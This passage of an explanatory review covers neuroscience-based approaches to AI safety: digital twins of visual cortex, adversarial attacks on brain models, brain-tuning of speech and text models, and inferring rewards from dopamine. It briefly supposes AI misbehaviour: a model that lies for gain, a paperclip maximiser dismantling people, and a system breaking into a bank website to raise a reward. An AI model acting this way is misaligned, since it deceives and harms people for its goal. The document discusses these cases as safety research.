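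Researchers can train the core on data from any neurons in the area, in any number of animals. That is why Wang and colleagues could train a core on eight mice and then needed little data from each new mouse. Mineault and colleagues conclude that two to three hours per session may be enough to model individual neurons well if the core is learned from many sessions, though higher visual areas may need longer.

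### Larger twins, and twins of monkeys and people

*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) tested this account with far more data. It used recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice, collected over 323 sessions. Its model can predict neural activity from the video alone, from the neurons' recent activity, or from both. The trained versions ranged from 1 million to 300 million weights.

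Accuracy rose steadily with the number of sessions, but predictions of neural activity hardly improved above 80 million weights. Willeke and colleagues conclude that accuracy is limited by data, not computing power, which fits the estimate that cores are hard to learn. The gains from more data were modest. When a version with 5 million weights predicted activity from both the video and the preceding second of activity, its correlation with single responses rose from 0.25 to 0.32 as the training data grew from 8 sessions to 323. These scores look low partly because, unlike Wang and colleagues', they are not corrected for the neurons' own variability. Willeke and colleagues suspect that their stimuli were not varied enough, in which case more hours of similar videos may add little.

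Tolias co-directs the Enigma Project at Stanford, which produced *OmniMouse* and aims to build a general model of brain activity. Stanford's undated page *The Enigma Project* describes models with about a billion weights and training runs on 64 high-end graphics processors. If the *OmniMouse* result holds, models of that size will be worth training only with richer recordings. The Simons Foundation's short biography, *Andreas Tolias*, says he aims to build AI that borrows from the brain and is "inherently interpretable". He also co-wrote *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, so its favourable view of twins is not independent.

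Twins of macaque areas use far fewer neurons. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) built separate twins for V1 and V4, each with a shared core and a readout for every neuron, and kept only neurons whose predicted responses had a correlation above 0.4 with their average recorded responses. This left 438 neurons in V1 (84% of those recorded) and 205 in V4 (52%). The threshold is fairly lenient, since a correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variance in the averaged responses. The lower share in V4 is consistent with the projection that V4 needs much longer recordings.

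For people, the largest models predict fMRI scans, because researchers can rarely record single neurons in the human visual cortex. Meta's *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) won the 2025 Algonauts competition for predicting brain responses to films. Its successor, TRIBE v2, takes video, sound and text. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) trained and tested it on more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. The model could predict the average response of a new group of people without further training. In the data set with the clearest scans, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group average, about twice as high as a typical individual's scan had with that average. One person's scan contains a lot of noise, so this comparison is less demanding than it sounds.

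TRIBE v2 also reproduced classic findings in simulated experiments. For example, it predicted that pictures of faces would activate the brain region known to respond most strongly to faces. Its accuracy kept improving as d'Ascoli and colleagues added more hours of scans per person, with no sign of levelling off. However, *RABBiT* (2026) reports that its later model of responses to speech predicts activity in visual regions better than TRIBE v2 does when both receive only sound.

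TRIBE v2 takes its features from pretrained AI models for video, sound and language, and learns how to combine them to match the scans. Because it doesn't learn its visual features from neurons, it isn't a sensory twin in Mineault and colleagues' sense. It is useful for planning neuroscience experiments but a doubtful source of robustness, since its features come from the kind of network that brain data is supposed to improve. Mineault and colleagues suggest another way to build a human twin, by training a core on macaque neurons and then adjusting it using human scans.

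### Can a network inherit robustness?

Even a perfect digital twin would improve other networks only if they could acquire its robustness by imitating it. Mineault and colleagues tested this in simulations, using a robust artificial network in place of the brain. This "teacher" was a small convolutional network trained adversarially. The task was MNIST-1D, a computer-generated set of one-dimensional signals based on handwritten digits.

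They trained some student networks on the teacher's labels alone. Others also had to match the teacher's similarity matrices at three layers, much as Li and colleagues had matched a network to mouse V1. As in the brain experiments, the matching used only clean examples. With the smallest training set and an L-infinity limit of 0.16, students trained on labels alone reached 45% robust accuracy, while students that also matched the teacher's representations reached 62%. Adversarial training without matching reached 68%.

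Matching therefore gained 17 percentage points, compared with 23 for adversarial training. This means responses to clean pictures can carry some information about altered ones, which partly answers the worry about the monkey IT experiment. A robust teacher does not use fragile patterns, so it responds similarly to two inputs that differ mainly in those patterns. A student trained to reproduce that similarity relies less on the patterns.

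But matching still did worse than adversarial training, and combining the two gained at most one percentage point over adversarial training alone. Mineault and colleagues note that a gain of this size could otherwise require about twice as much computation. The simulation was also easier than working with a real brain, because the teacher was robust by design and the student could match all of its activity exactly. An electrode array or microscope captures only a small, noisy sample of a brain's activity.

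Mineault and colleagues repeated the simulation on CIFAR-10 with noise added to the teacher's activity. The benefit of matching shrank as the noise increased, and eventually disappeared. This result is the strongest argument for using a twin to remove noise from recordings, and it agrees with the mouse experiment, where the raw data did not help.

A twin, though, replaces random errors with systematic errors of its own, which don't average out over many examples as random ones do. The mouse twins described above leave roughly half of a typical neuron's repeatable response unexplained. The simulations did not test how much systematic error a student could tolerate.

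### Attacks on models of the brain

When Mineault and colleagues published their roadmap, they knew of no one who had trained a network to imitate neural data at scale and then tested its adversarial robustness. As of October 2026, still no one appears to have published an attack on a twin that learned its core from recordings, though two experiments come close.

In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty attacked models of three human brain areas, which respond most to faces, bodies and places respectively. Each model consisted of a frozen image network and a set of weights that converted its activity into predicted fMRI responses. The perturbations had an L2 limit of 5, and people could not detect them in a pilot test. In one example, perturbing a photograph of a face pushed the predicted response of the face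 area well outside its normal range, while a scrambled version of the same perturbation had little or no effect. Predictions from models built on adversarially trained networks changed much less under attack and were similarly accurate on ordinary photographs.

The ordinary models' weakness came from their image networks, which had not been trained on brain data. A twin whose core was trained on neural data might do better, but TRIBE v2 may well have the same problem because it also relies on pretrained networks.

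In the other experiment, *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) attacked a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose connections follow the connectome, a map of the wiring between the fly's neurons. Other researchers had trained the model to detect motion, without fitting it to recordings of neural activity. Dhawan used PGD to look for the smallest L-infinity change that would make the model misjudge the direction of a moving striped pattern by more than 90 degrees.

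For patterns of medium contrast, the changes needed to fool the fly model were about twice as large as those needed to fool a convolutional network with the same number of weights. At a contrast of 0.5, the attacker had to change brightness by 27% of the contrast to fool the fly model and 14% to fool the convolutional network. But larger convolutional networks closed most of the gap, and at the lowest contrasts the largest ones did slightly better than the fly model. The fly model also differs from these networks in other ways, such as its recurrent connections and training schedule, so even its advantage over the small network may not come from the wiring.

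A proper test of a sensory twin would be fairly easy to start. Researchers could freeze a published core, train a classifier on its features, and attack the combined model with PGD and AutoAttack. They would need to compare that model with an adversarially trained network of similar size. Because mouse vision is coarse, they would also need to compare it with an ordinary network that receives equally blurred input.

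If the twin turned out to be fragile, the next step would be to show the adversarial images to the animal. If the responses of the animal's neurons changed as the twin predicted, the brain would be fragile too. If they barely changed, the twin would be wrong, and the new recordings could help correct it.

Mineault and colleagues recommend building robust twins by combining adversarial training with measured responses to adversarial stimuli. The measurements are essential because, without them, a twin could owe its robustness entirely to adversarial training, and a network that copied it would gain nothing from the brain. Even with them, a faithful twin of monkey IT might do no better than adversarial training, given the sensitivity to adversarial stimuli that Guo and colleagues found in IT neurons.

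### Looking inside a twin

A twin could still help researchers study how brains form stable representations, but only if its internal steps correspond to the brain's. Accurate predictions don't establish that they do. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) compared twins of mouse V1 that had the same training data and objective but different architectures. Prediction accuracy gave some information about the twins' internal representations but did not fully characterise them. A researcher who analysed one of these twins might therefore learn how that network processes images rather than how the mouse does.

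Even when anatomy fixes the wiring, an explanation based on one trained copy of the fly model might not hold for another. Dhawan examined 50 copies that shared the same connections and differed only in what they had learned. In 25 of them, a search found a small group of cell types that could preserve the tuning of the main motion-detecting cells. Silencing the output of those motion-detecting cells badly impaired motion detection in 40 copies but not in the other 10.

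More anatomical data could help narrow down the possibilities. The MICrONS project recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one cubic millimetre of a single mouse's visual cortex, then used electron microscopy to map about 500 million of the synapses in the same tissue. The mapping destroyed the tissue, so researchers can't record its responses to new stimuli. Wang and colleagues built a digital twin of the tissue with their pretrained core, which raised median scores on natural videos from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76. Researchers can now test new stimuli on the twin and relate the predicted responses to the real wiring.

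Some of the twin's weights reflect anatomy that it never received as input. Wang and colleagues used the readout weights alone to identify which of 11 cell types a neuron belonged to, with 32% accuracy compared with 9% for guessing. They cite related work in which the same weights helped predict which neurons connect to each other. However, readout weights describe what each neuron responds to, not how the brain produces that response. To find out how robustness arises, researchers would also have to compare the steps inside the core with the mapped circuit.

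## Fine-tuning speech and language models on brain recordings

The methods described so far copy how animals see. A safe system also has to understand what people mean and judge whether an action is acceptable, and researchers need brain recordings from people for these abilities. They usually start with a trained speech or language model and fine-tune it (train it a little further) to predict brain activity.

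### Supervising the thinking process

When someone labels an action as wrong, the label records only the outcome of their thinking, so a model trained on such labels may learn a shortcut, such as treating certain words as signs of wrongdoing. A brain recording made while the person was deciding contains some information about how they reached that judgment. Mineault and colleagues compare training on such recordings to process supervision, which rewards a model for the steps of its reasoning as well as for its answer. Process supervision has improved language models' mathematical reasoning, but collecting good examples of the steps is slow and expensive.

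Mineault and colleagues expect recordings to be most useful where people can't describe the steps in their own thinking. Drivers who avoid an accident can rarely explain how they did it, and people may not know or admit their own motives. But the fMRI data sets used for this work contain only about one image every two seconds. A driver reacts faster than that, so a scan blurs the steps of a quick decision together and loses their order.

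The roadmap describes three schemes. Representation matching applies much the same idea as neural regularization to experiences such as listening to a podcast. Under the "brain token" scheme, a reasoning model would generate hidden intermediate outputs that stand for a person's brain activity on the same problem, then base its answer on them. Under the search scheme, a program that explores a tree of possible moves, such as a Go program, would learn to visit each option about as often as neural activity suggests a person considers it.

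Researchers have tested representation matching several times, but nobody appears to have published a test of brain tokens or neurally guided search. In 2024, Mineault and colleagues knew of no attempt to fine-tune a model on brain recordings of people playing games.

### Brain-tuning on stories

*Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (Moussa, Klakow and Toneva, 2024) applied representation matching to speech models to try to get them to rely more on meaning. Earlier work had found that these models predicted activity in the brain's language regions mostly through low-level features of the sound, such as which speech sounds followed one another.

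Moussa and colleagues used public fMRI recordings of eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories, 27 in all, from the storytelling podcast *The Moth Radio Hour*. A scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. The researchers kept the 30,000 to 50,000 voxels per person that responded most consistently when the same story was repeated. Most of these were in language regions thought to process meaning, and the rest were in the auditory cortex.

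The models turn 16 seconds of audio into a series of output vectors $o_1, \dots, o_N$. Brain-tuning averages these vectors and uses a linear layer, with weights $W$ and constants $c$, to predict the recorded activity $y$ of all the voxels:

$$L = \left\lVert W\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} o_i\right) + c - y \right\rVert^2$$

Training adjusts the linear layer and most of the speech model but leaves the first layers, which process the raw sound, unchanged. Moussa and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each listener on 24 stories, used two more to decide when to stop training, and tested brain similarity on the last one.

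They did this with three model families: Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT, which learn by filling in masked parts of recordings, and the part of Whisper that encodes sound. The versions they used had about 90 million weights each. They also trained several controls:

- The shuffled control used real scans but paired them with the wrong parts of the stories.
- The speech-model control replaced the scans with the internal activity of a larger version of Whisper.
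- The audio control gave Wav2vec2.0 more of its ordinary training, using the same stories.
- The text-model control trained Wav2vec2.0 to match the internal activity of GPT-2 or Llama 2, two language models trained on text.

Brain-tuning improved predictions of activity in the language regions by about 30% for Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT, but not significantly for Whisper. It did not significantly improve predictions in the primary auditory regions for any of the models. To find out how much of the match between model and brain activity came from low-level sound features, Moussa and colleagues removed from the models' activity whatever those features could predict, then measured the match again. If the match fell from 0.30 to 0.12, for example, low-level features would account for 60% of the original match. After brain-tuning, this percentage fell in the language regions for all three model families.

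The models also got better at recognising speech, identifying single words and phonemes (the basic sounds of a language), and matching spoken requests to actions such as setting an alarm. They didn't consistently improve at recognising emotions. Extra training on the audio changed little, and shuffled scans generally made performance worse, so the correct pairing of scans and stories evidently matters. This result is clearer than the one Federer and colleagues got with monkey V1, where shuffled data worked nearly as well as real data.

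It is less clear that the scans added anything specific to brains. The largest gains came on identifying phonemes and sorting sentences into the categories of a speech data set designed to cover different sounds and dialects. Neither task is obviously about meaning, but Moussa and colleagues argue that information about meaning helps with both, because Wav2vec2.0 also improved on them when it learned from a text model, Llama 2, instead of brain scans. It did slightly better on these tasks with Llama 2 than with the scans, so a text model may supply much of the same information without a scanner.

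The benefit of brain-tuning was smaller when Moussa and colleagues used less brain data or started with a larger model. After brain-tuning, the 90-million-weight HuBERT performed nearly as well as the ordinary 320-million-weight version on the tasks they compared. They measured task performance and similarity to the brain, but not safety-relevant behaviour such as resistance to attacks or refusal of harmful requests.

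### Moral judgments in the scanner

The experiment most closely related to AI safety is in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024). It used brain scans of people making moral judgments, which Koster-Hale and colleagues had published in 2013. The volunteers read short scenarios about moral, immoral and neutral actions, and rated each action on a four-point scale.

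Karpov and colleagues fine-tuned four text models with 108 million to 864 million weights: two sizes of BERT and the related models RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They added one output layer to predict brain activity, which they had reduced to 1,024 regions. They added another to classify whether actions in everyday situations are wrong, using the commonsense part of the ETHICS benchmark. They trained some models on ETHICS alone, some on the brain scans alone and some on both, in different orders.

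The table shows average accuracy on the standard ETHICS test questions, where guessing would score about 50%. The best run is in brackets.

| Model | ETHICS only | ETHICS and scans |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% (71.7%) | 57.0% (73.7%) |
| BERT-large | 59.2% (79.3%) | 62.0% (85.4%) |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% (91.8%) | 80.6% (91.4%) |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% (92.3%) | 52.9% (70.0%) |

Adding the scans gave no consistent benefit, and training on the scans alone didn't help either. But the runs varied so much that the experiment could have detected only a large effect. DeBERTa's average accuracy with scans is close to that of guessing, which suggests that most of those nine runs failed to learn the task. Only three runs trained DeBERTa on ETHICS alone, so even its apparent drop in accuracy could be partly chance.

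Karpov and colleagues also measured how well the models' activity predicted held-out scans, using the correlation between predicted and recorded responses. The average for DeBERTa was 0.271 before fine-tuning and 0.273 after training on both kinds of data. For BERT-large it fell from 0.217 to 0.213, and for RoBERTa-large from 0.173 to 0.156. The models predicted activity in regions linked to moral reasoning no better than in the visual regions used as a control.

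Fine-tuning therefore failed to make the models more brain-like, so the experiment didn't test whether a model with more human-like representations of moral situations would make better moral judgments. Even a higher ETHICS score would have been only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can correctly classify lying as wrong and still lie when it has something to gain.

### Explanations for the null result

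Karpov and colleagues mainly blame a lack of data, and so do Mineault and colleagues, who recommend recording a few people for tens or ideally hundreds of hours each. The speech results support this explanation, since Moussa and colleagues found that brain-tuning helped less with fewer scans. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) found the same pattern in models that predict brain responses to language, where the benefit of fine-tuning grew as the researchers added stories.

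The signal may also have been too coarse. Moussa and colleagues predicted at least 30,000 voxels per person, while Karpov and colleagues predicted 1,024 regions, each of which combines many voxels. Koster-Hale and colleagues had already decoded information about moral judgments from these scans. If that information lay in fine patterns within a region, combining the voxels would have removed much of it. Timing seems a less serious problem. The 2026 study found that training on fMRI also improved predictions of electrocorticography (ECoG), which records much faster changes through electrodes on the surface of the brain. A model can therefore learn something about fast language processing from slow scans, although moral judgment may be harder to capture.

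The more worrying possibility for the whole approach is that the recordings contain nothing useful that text lacks. People write a great deal about right and wrong, and the ETHICS labels directly supply the judgments that a scan records only indirectly. Speech models had learned mostly from sound, so they clearly lacked something that brain data could add. A text model has already learned from words, and Llama 2 worked well as a substitute for brain scans, which suggests that words may be enough.

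The moral-judgment experiment can't settle this, because too little data or too coarse a signal could explain why brain similarity didn't rise. A better experiment would first have to show that fine-tuning helps a model more accurately predict brain scans of new people making moral judgments. It could then compare that model with one trained on extra written judgments that cost the same to collect, and test how both behave when a harmful action would help them complete a task.

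### Text models after 2024

Much of the later research on brain-tuning uses it to study the brain. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) compares the layers of speech models with stages of human hearing. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) is about predicting brain activity more widely and with less data. *RABBiT* uses brain-tuning to predict how new listeners' brains respond to speech. Better predictions of brain activity could eventually help with safety, but they don't by themselves show that a model is safer.

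In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) tested what happens when a model becomes less brain-like. They used BERT, GPT-2 and a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion weights, and scans of people reading a *Harry Potter* chapter or stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. They added an output layer that learned to predict the scans, but reversed its training signal before passing it back to the rest of the model, which removed information the layer could have used. At the same time, ordinary language training kept the model good at predicting words. The control model went through the same procedure with the scans in the wrong order.

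On a benchmark of more than 200 language tests, the less brain-like models did worse than the controls overall. Models trained to be more brain-like did better than the controls in every setting, and better than the original models, before any fine-tuning, in most settings.

These results show that information useful for predicting the brain is also useful for language, but not that the scans contain information missing from text. Language regions respond to grammar and meaning, so removing everything that predicts those regions probably removes some information about grammar and meaning. Merlin and Toneva counted how often one model significantly beat another, which gives little idea of how large the differences were. They mention safety as a reason for interest in brain-like models, but they tested only linguistic ability.

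### Scans of people solving logic problems

Kean et al. (2026) combined fMRI of healthy adults with tests of people who have severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, and found that logical reasoning and language depend on distinct brain systems. Training a model to match activity in language regions, recorded while people listen to stories, might therefore teach it little about how people reason.

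*Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (Xiao, Du and Lin, 2026) used brain scans of ten adults solving 70 logic problems. The task was to decide whether a conclusion followed from three premises. The problems contained made-up words, so nobody could answer from general knowledge. People got 86.4% right, and the ten language models, which had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights, scored between 71.4% and 97.1%.

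Across all the problems, the models' activity accounted for about 76% of the explainable variance in the brain's reasoning regions, but only about 27% within each of the two problem types. Much of the apparent match therefore came from models and brains both responding differently to the two types, rather than from detailed similarity in how they solve a problem.

Xiao and colleagues then used the scans to change the models' answers. They fitted weights $W$ that predict a person's brain activity $y$ from a model's internal state $x$, and calculated how to change that state to increase the similarity $S$ between prediction and recording:

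$$g = W^\top \nabla_{Wx} S(Wx, y)$$

Pushing the state along $g$ while the model was running could correct every wrong answer in the six models the researchers tested. This is less impressive than it sounds because each problem had only two possible answers, so any push that changed a wrong answer made it right, and because the researchers combined the successes from ten people's scans. A more informative result is that pushes of the same strength worked less often when random numbers replaced the scans. Scans of reasoning regions also worked better than scans of language regions.

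Averaging the successful pushes gave a single direction that improved four of the six models on new problems. The researchers chose those pushes by checking which ones led to the correct answer, so the direction reflects the correct answers as well as the scans. The same applies to their fine-tuning method, which trains a model to reproduce the successfully corrected states. Fine-tuning improved accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, and the gains extended to problems with reordered or additional premises. Most models also improved on a third type of logic problem absent from the training set.

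This is the best evidence so far that brain data can add something to a text model, and generalising to unfamiliar problems is part of robustness in the roadmap's sense. But Xiao and colleagues measured only logical accuracy, and more accurate reasoning would make a model safer or more dangerous depending on whether its aims are good.

*Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) compared multimodal models, which process images as well as text, with brain scans of people playing games, but did not train the models on the scans. In a preliminary analysis, the written reasoning of one model, Qwen3.5, predicted brain activity less well (a correlation of 0.012) than its final answer did (0.031). If this holds up, a model's visible reasoning may be a poor guide to human thought even when the model and the person reach the same decision.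 The researchers caution that the length of the reasoning or the position of the words could explain the gap.

### Steering attention with EEG

Brain recordings can also guide a language model without changing its weights. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to set how strongly each word influences the processing of others. Muttenthaler, Hollenstein and Barrett (2020), in *Human brain activity for machine attention*, used EEG to inform an attention model. EEG tracks brain activity fast enough to relate it to single words as a person reads.

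In *Steering Transformer Attention with Human EEG*, Short, Basart and Erisken (2026) calculated attention weights from the EEG of people reading text and inserted them into the early layers of the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The weights gave less importance to alpha rhythms and more to the slower theta and faster gamma rhythms. Accuracy on reading comprehension rose by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points. Averaging the EEG over many readers worked particularly well, probably because it reduced noise. Shuffled or misaligned EEG did not give the same gains, so the timing of the signal seems to matter. The effect is small, and Short and colleagues call the results preliminary. They did not test whether steering made the model safer.

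*Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* (Andric, 2025) uses brain activity as coordinates for describing a language model's internal states. Andric built a map of how people's MEG signals vary from word to word, extracted its main dimensions, and trained small add-on networks to place the model's internal states along them. This is closer to assurance, since people could use such dimensions to monitor a model as well as steer it. Andric checked the dimensions against word lists and labels for names. To monitor a model for deception, researchers would need recordings that distinguish honest from dishonest intent, and would then have to show that the same distinction holds in the model's internal states.

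## Inferring the brain's reward functions and values

A network with a V1 front end or a language model fine-tuned on brain scans can pursue any goal. To influence the goal, engineers have to choose the reward function. Mineault and colleagues evaluate a proposal in which engineers would find out what the human brain rewards, then build an AI system's reward function from the parts that support care and cooperation. The engineers would leave out whatever leads to aggression, power-seeking or flattery.

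Nobody has a working model of a human value system. Neuroscientists understand the brain's rewards for food fairly well, partly because obesity treatments target them. They know much less about the rewards behind affection, parental care and social recognition, which matter most for this proposal. So far, researchers have several methods for inferring rewards and a few hypotheses about how the social ones might work.

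Copying rewards is appealing because a reward function does not depend on the hardware that learns from it. Engineers could use the same function in a machine built quite differently from a brain, and it might hold up better in new situations than copied behaviour would. Mineault and colleagues illustrate the stakes with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent system tasked with making paperclips that takes apart everything on Earth, including people, for raw material. A system whose rewards included a human-like aversion to suffering would have a reason to stop.

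### Reading rewards from dopamine

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Many versions keep an estimate $V(s)$ of the total future reward to expect from situation $s$. When the agent moves from $s$ to a new situation $s'$ and receives reward $r$, it calculates a prediction error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A positive $\delta$ means things went better than expected, so the agent raises its estimate for $s$.

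Neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, behave much like this formula. They fire more after an unexpected reward and less when an expected one fails to arrive. Mineault and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the prediction error and working backwards to the reward:

$$r = \delta - \gamma V(s') + V(s)$$

If $\delta$ is 0.3, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and both situations have a value of 1, the reward is 0.3 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.4.

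The difficulty is that nobody can read $V$ directly. If the starting situation had a value of 2 instead of 1, the same dopamine signal would imply a reward of 1.4. If it had a value of 0, the reward would be −0.6, so the event would have been unpleasant. More generally, suppose researchers overestimate the value of each situation by some amount $\Phi(s)$. They will then infer the reward

$$\hat{r} = r + \Phi(s) - \gamma\Phi(s')$$

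which fits the recordings exactly as well as the true one. Since $\Phi$ can be any function, so many reward functions fit that the recordings alone can't pick one out.

In theory, an AI system that maximised $\hat{r}$ would still behave like one that maximised $r$. If we add up $\hat{r}$ over a whole course of events, discounting later steps by $\gamma$, the extra terms cancel except for the first, $\Phi(s_0)$. This changes the total by the same amount for every course of events that starts in the same situation, so their ranking stays the same.

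But that result requires the prediction error for every possible step, including steps the animal never takes. An animal that has learned its surroundings well is rarely surprised, so its prediction errors are usually close to zero. Its estimates also keep changing as it learns. And the proposal is to edit human rewards as well as reproduce them. To keep care and remove aggression, engineers would have to know which events are rewarding in themselves, but $\hat{r}$ mixes the reward with the researchers' errors about expectations.

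Real dopamine neurons don't all carry the same signal. Some seem to track different kinds of reward, and their activity depends on the animal's internal state. Mineault and colleagues accept that a full solution would have to account for all of this.

Songbirds are the most encouraging case, because researchers have traced a secondary reward in them. A secondary reward is learned, whereas a primary reward is specified by the animal's genes. A young bird memorises an adult tutor's song, then practises until its own song matches. Its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when a note sounds better than expected and go quiet when it sounds worse, within milliseconds. The brain areas that learned the tutor's song calculate the comparison and pass it to older reward circuits. People may acquire cultural or aesthetic values in a similar way, but values such as a sense of justice are much harder to measure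 than a song.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from what someone does and looks for a reward function that would explain it. It needs no brain recordings, but it does need an assumption about how well people pursue what they want. A common assumption is that people choose better options more often, though not always:

$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = e^{\beta\,(Q_a - Q_b)}$$

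$P(a)$ and $P(b)$ are the probabilities of choosing options $a$ and $b$, $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ are what the options are worth to the person, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better one.

If a smoker lights up on 73% of evenings, the ratio of smoking to abstaining is about 2.7, so its natural log, $\beta(Q_a - Q_b)$, is about 1. Smoking is then worth 1 more to this person than abstaining if $\beta$ is 1, and 2 more if $\beta$ is 0.5. The data can't separate these cases, because the choices depend only on the product. They also can't rule out that the smoker would rather quit and keeps failing. In that case the inferred difference has the wrong sign, and an AI system that took the choices at face value would buy cigarettes for someone who wants to quit.

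A reward function that gives zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes no action better than another. Researchers rule out such reward functions by adding assumptions, so the accuracy of the inferred values depends on those assumptions.

Brain data could help here because it provides evidence about reward that does not come from choices. According to Mineault and colleagues, several studies have inferred rewards from behaviour and then compared them with neural activity, but have generally not used dopamine prediction errors in the inference. Using both behaviour and prediction errors to infer rewards might reduce the number of reward functions that fit. Researchers would still need a model of human error, because someone has to decide whether a craving counts as a value.

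The method also becomes hard to compute when there are many possible situations. Researchers also learn little about values from most laboratory tasks. Volunteers gamble for small sums or choose between two slot machines, which isolates one mechanism at a time. Mineault and colleagues want studies of people making decisions in more natural settings, where affection, curiosity or social approval is at stake.

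### Comparing training objectives with brain data

Another approach is to train networks on different objectives, measure how closely each network resembles the brain, and infer that the brain has something like the objective of the closest match. This has worked for coarse comparisons. Deep networks match the visual system better than older computer-vision models do. Networks that learn from unlabelled pictures match it about as well as those that learn from labelled ones, which makes it less likely that the brain needs anything like a labelled training set.

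To make finer distinctions, researchers would need scores that keep improving as models get closer to the brain. Mineault and colleagues looked for this trend in Brain-Score, a public benchmark that compares models with neural recordings and behaviour. They plotted models' scores on nine visual data sets in order of submission and found that the scores had stayed roughly flat for six years. Over a similar period, ordinary AI benchmarks went from hard to nearly solved.

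Linsley and colleagues (2023) found that as image classifiers became more accurate, they matched the inferior temporal cortex (IT) less well. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) found that scaling up models improved their match to neural recordings only modestly. So making models more accurate or larger is not a dependable way to arrive at the brain's objective.

The models may be too alike for the scores to tell them apart. Most were built for engineering purposes and may have converged on similar representations. The scores may also be poor at separating objectives that do differ. In one study that Mineault and colleagues cite, a language model trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate between English and German predicted people's brain responses to English podcasts equally well. The listeners spoke only English, so their brains were almost certainly not learning to translate.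 Both objectives had produced features that happen to be useful for describing language.

The scores also depend on how researchers calculate them. Researchers usually fit a weighted sum of a network's units to each neuron's responses, often with far more weights than pictures. With 2,000 units and 500 pictures, such a fit can typically reproduce the training responses perfectly, whatever the network's objective was. Performance on new pictures is more informative, but it depends partly on how many independent patterns the network's activity contains, and small changes in the procedure can change how the models rank.

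*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* compared mouse V1 twins and showed that the problem remains with newer models. Mineault and colleagues recommend data sets designed to tell models apart, a much wider range of training objectives, and experiments that show an animal the stimuli on which two models disagree most.

Even if all this succeeded, it would reveal little about what the animal wants. For example, the objective that best explains the visual cortex might be to predict the next moment of visual input. Knowing that would be useful for building robust perception, but not for inferring the animal's values.

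### Byrnes's Learning and Steering Subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, thinks the adult brain's learned representations are the wrong place to look for values. He set out his alternative in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of posts from early 2022 that he last revised in January 2026. The series is about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would learn and think by methods similar to the brain's.

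In *Two subsystems*, the third post in the series, Byrnes divides the brain by whether each part learns from scratch. The Learning Subsystem is more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. Its output is useless early in life and improves with experience. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and contains specific rules set by the genome. For example, one rule produces goosebumps in the cold, and another responds to undernourishment by starting to reward the cortex for getting food.

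In Byrnes's account, the Steering Subsystem's most important function is to send reward and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. He uses this to explain why squirrel and human cortexes learn such different things despite similar learning algorithms. In his deliberately simplified example, the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human brainstem rewards high social status. He calls the innate sources of reward "drives" and argues that every human motivation, including the desire to be fair, ultimately depends on them.

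He sorts the drives that a programmer could give an AGI by where they come from and what they are for:

- Some are probably necessary for general intelligence, such as curiosity early in training.
- Others exist in people but are not needed for intelligence, such as the social instincts behind love, guilt and loyalty.
- The remainder are unlike anything in an animal, such as a drive to increase the balance of a bank account.

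Byrnes argues that intelligence doesn't need social instincts, because some sociopaths are highly capable. They can answer questions about ethics correctly without caring about it. He therefore expects developers to work out the learning algorithm, add curiosity, and then reward whatever they want done. For example, rewarding a system for increasing a bank balance would work well at first, but it would fail once the system became clever enough to borrow money or break into the bank's website.

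His preferred approach is to reverse-engineer the innate drives behind human social and moral feelings, edit them, and install the result in an AGI. He also supports work on controlling its motivations more directly, because nobody knows which approach will be feasible. As of the January 2026 revision, he says that nobody understands how the brain implements any drive related to altruism.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls the two-subsystem picture a remarkable synthesis. Its author proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised cost functions to train different parts of the cortex. But the premise that the cortex learns from scratch is controversial. In his *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes lists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Joshua Tenenbaum among researchers who would probably reject it, because they think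 evolution built specialised knowledge into the cortex. If they are right, some of what makes people moral may be in the cortex from birth, and a faithful copy of the hypothalamus and brainstem would leave it out.

Byrnes's best reply is that if a programmer sets the reward of a game-playing system such as MuZero to zero in every situation, the system acts at random forever and never develops a sense of justice. He adds that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociality as well as aggression. The rodent findings are good evidence that innate circuits matter for social behaviour, but weaker evidence that they are its only innate source.

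### A proposed circuit for compassion and spite

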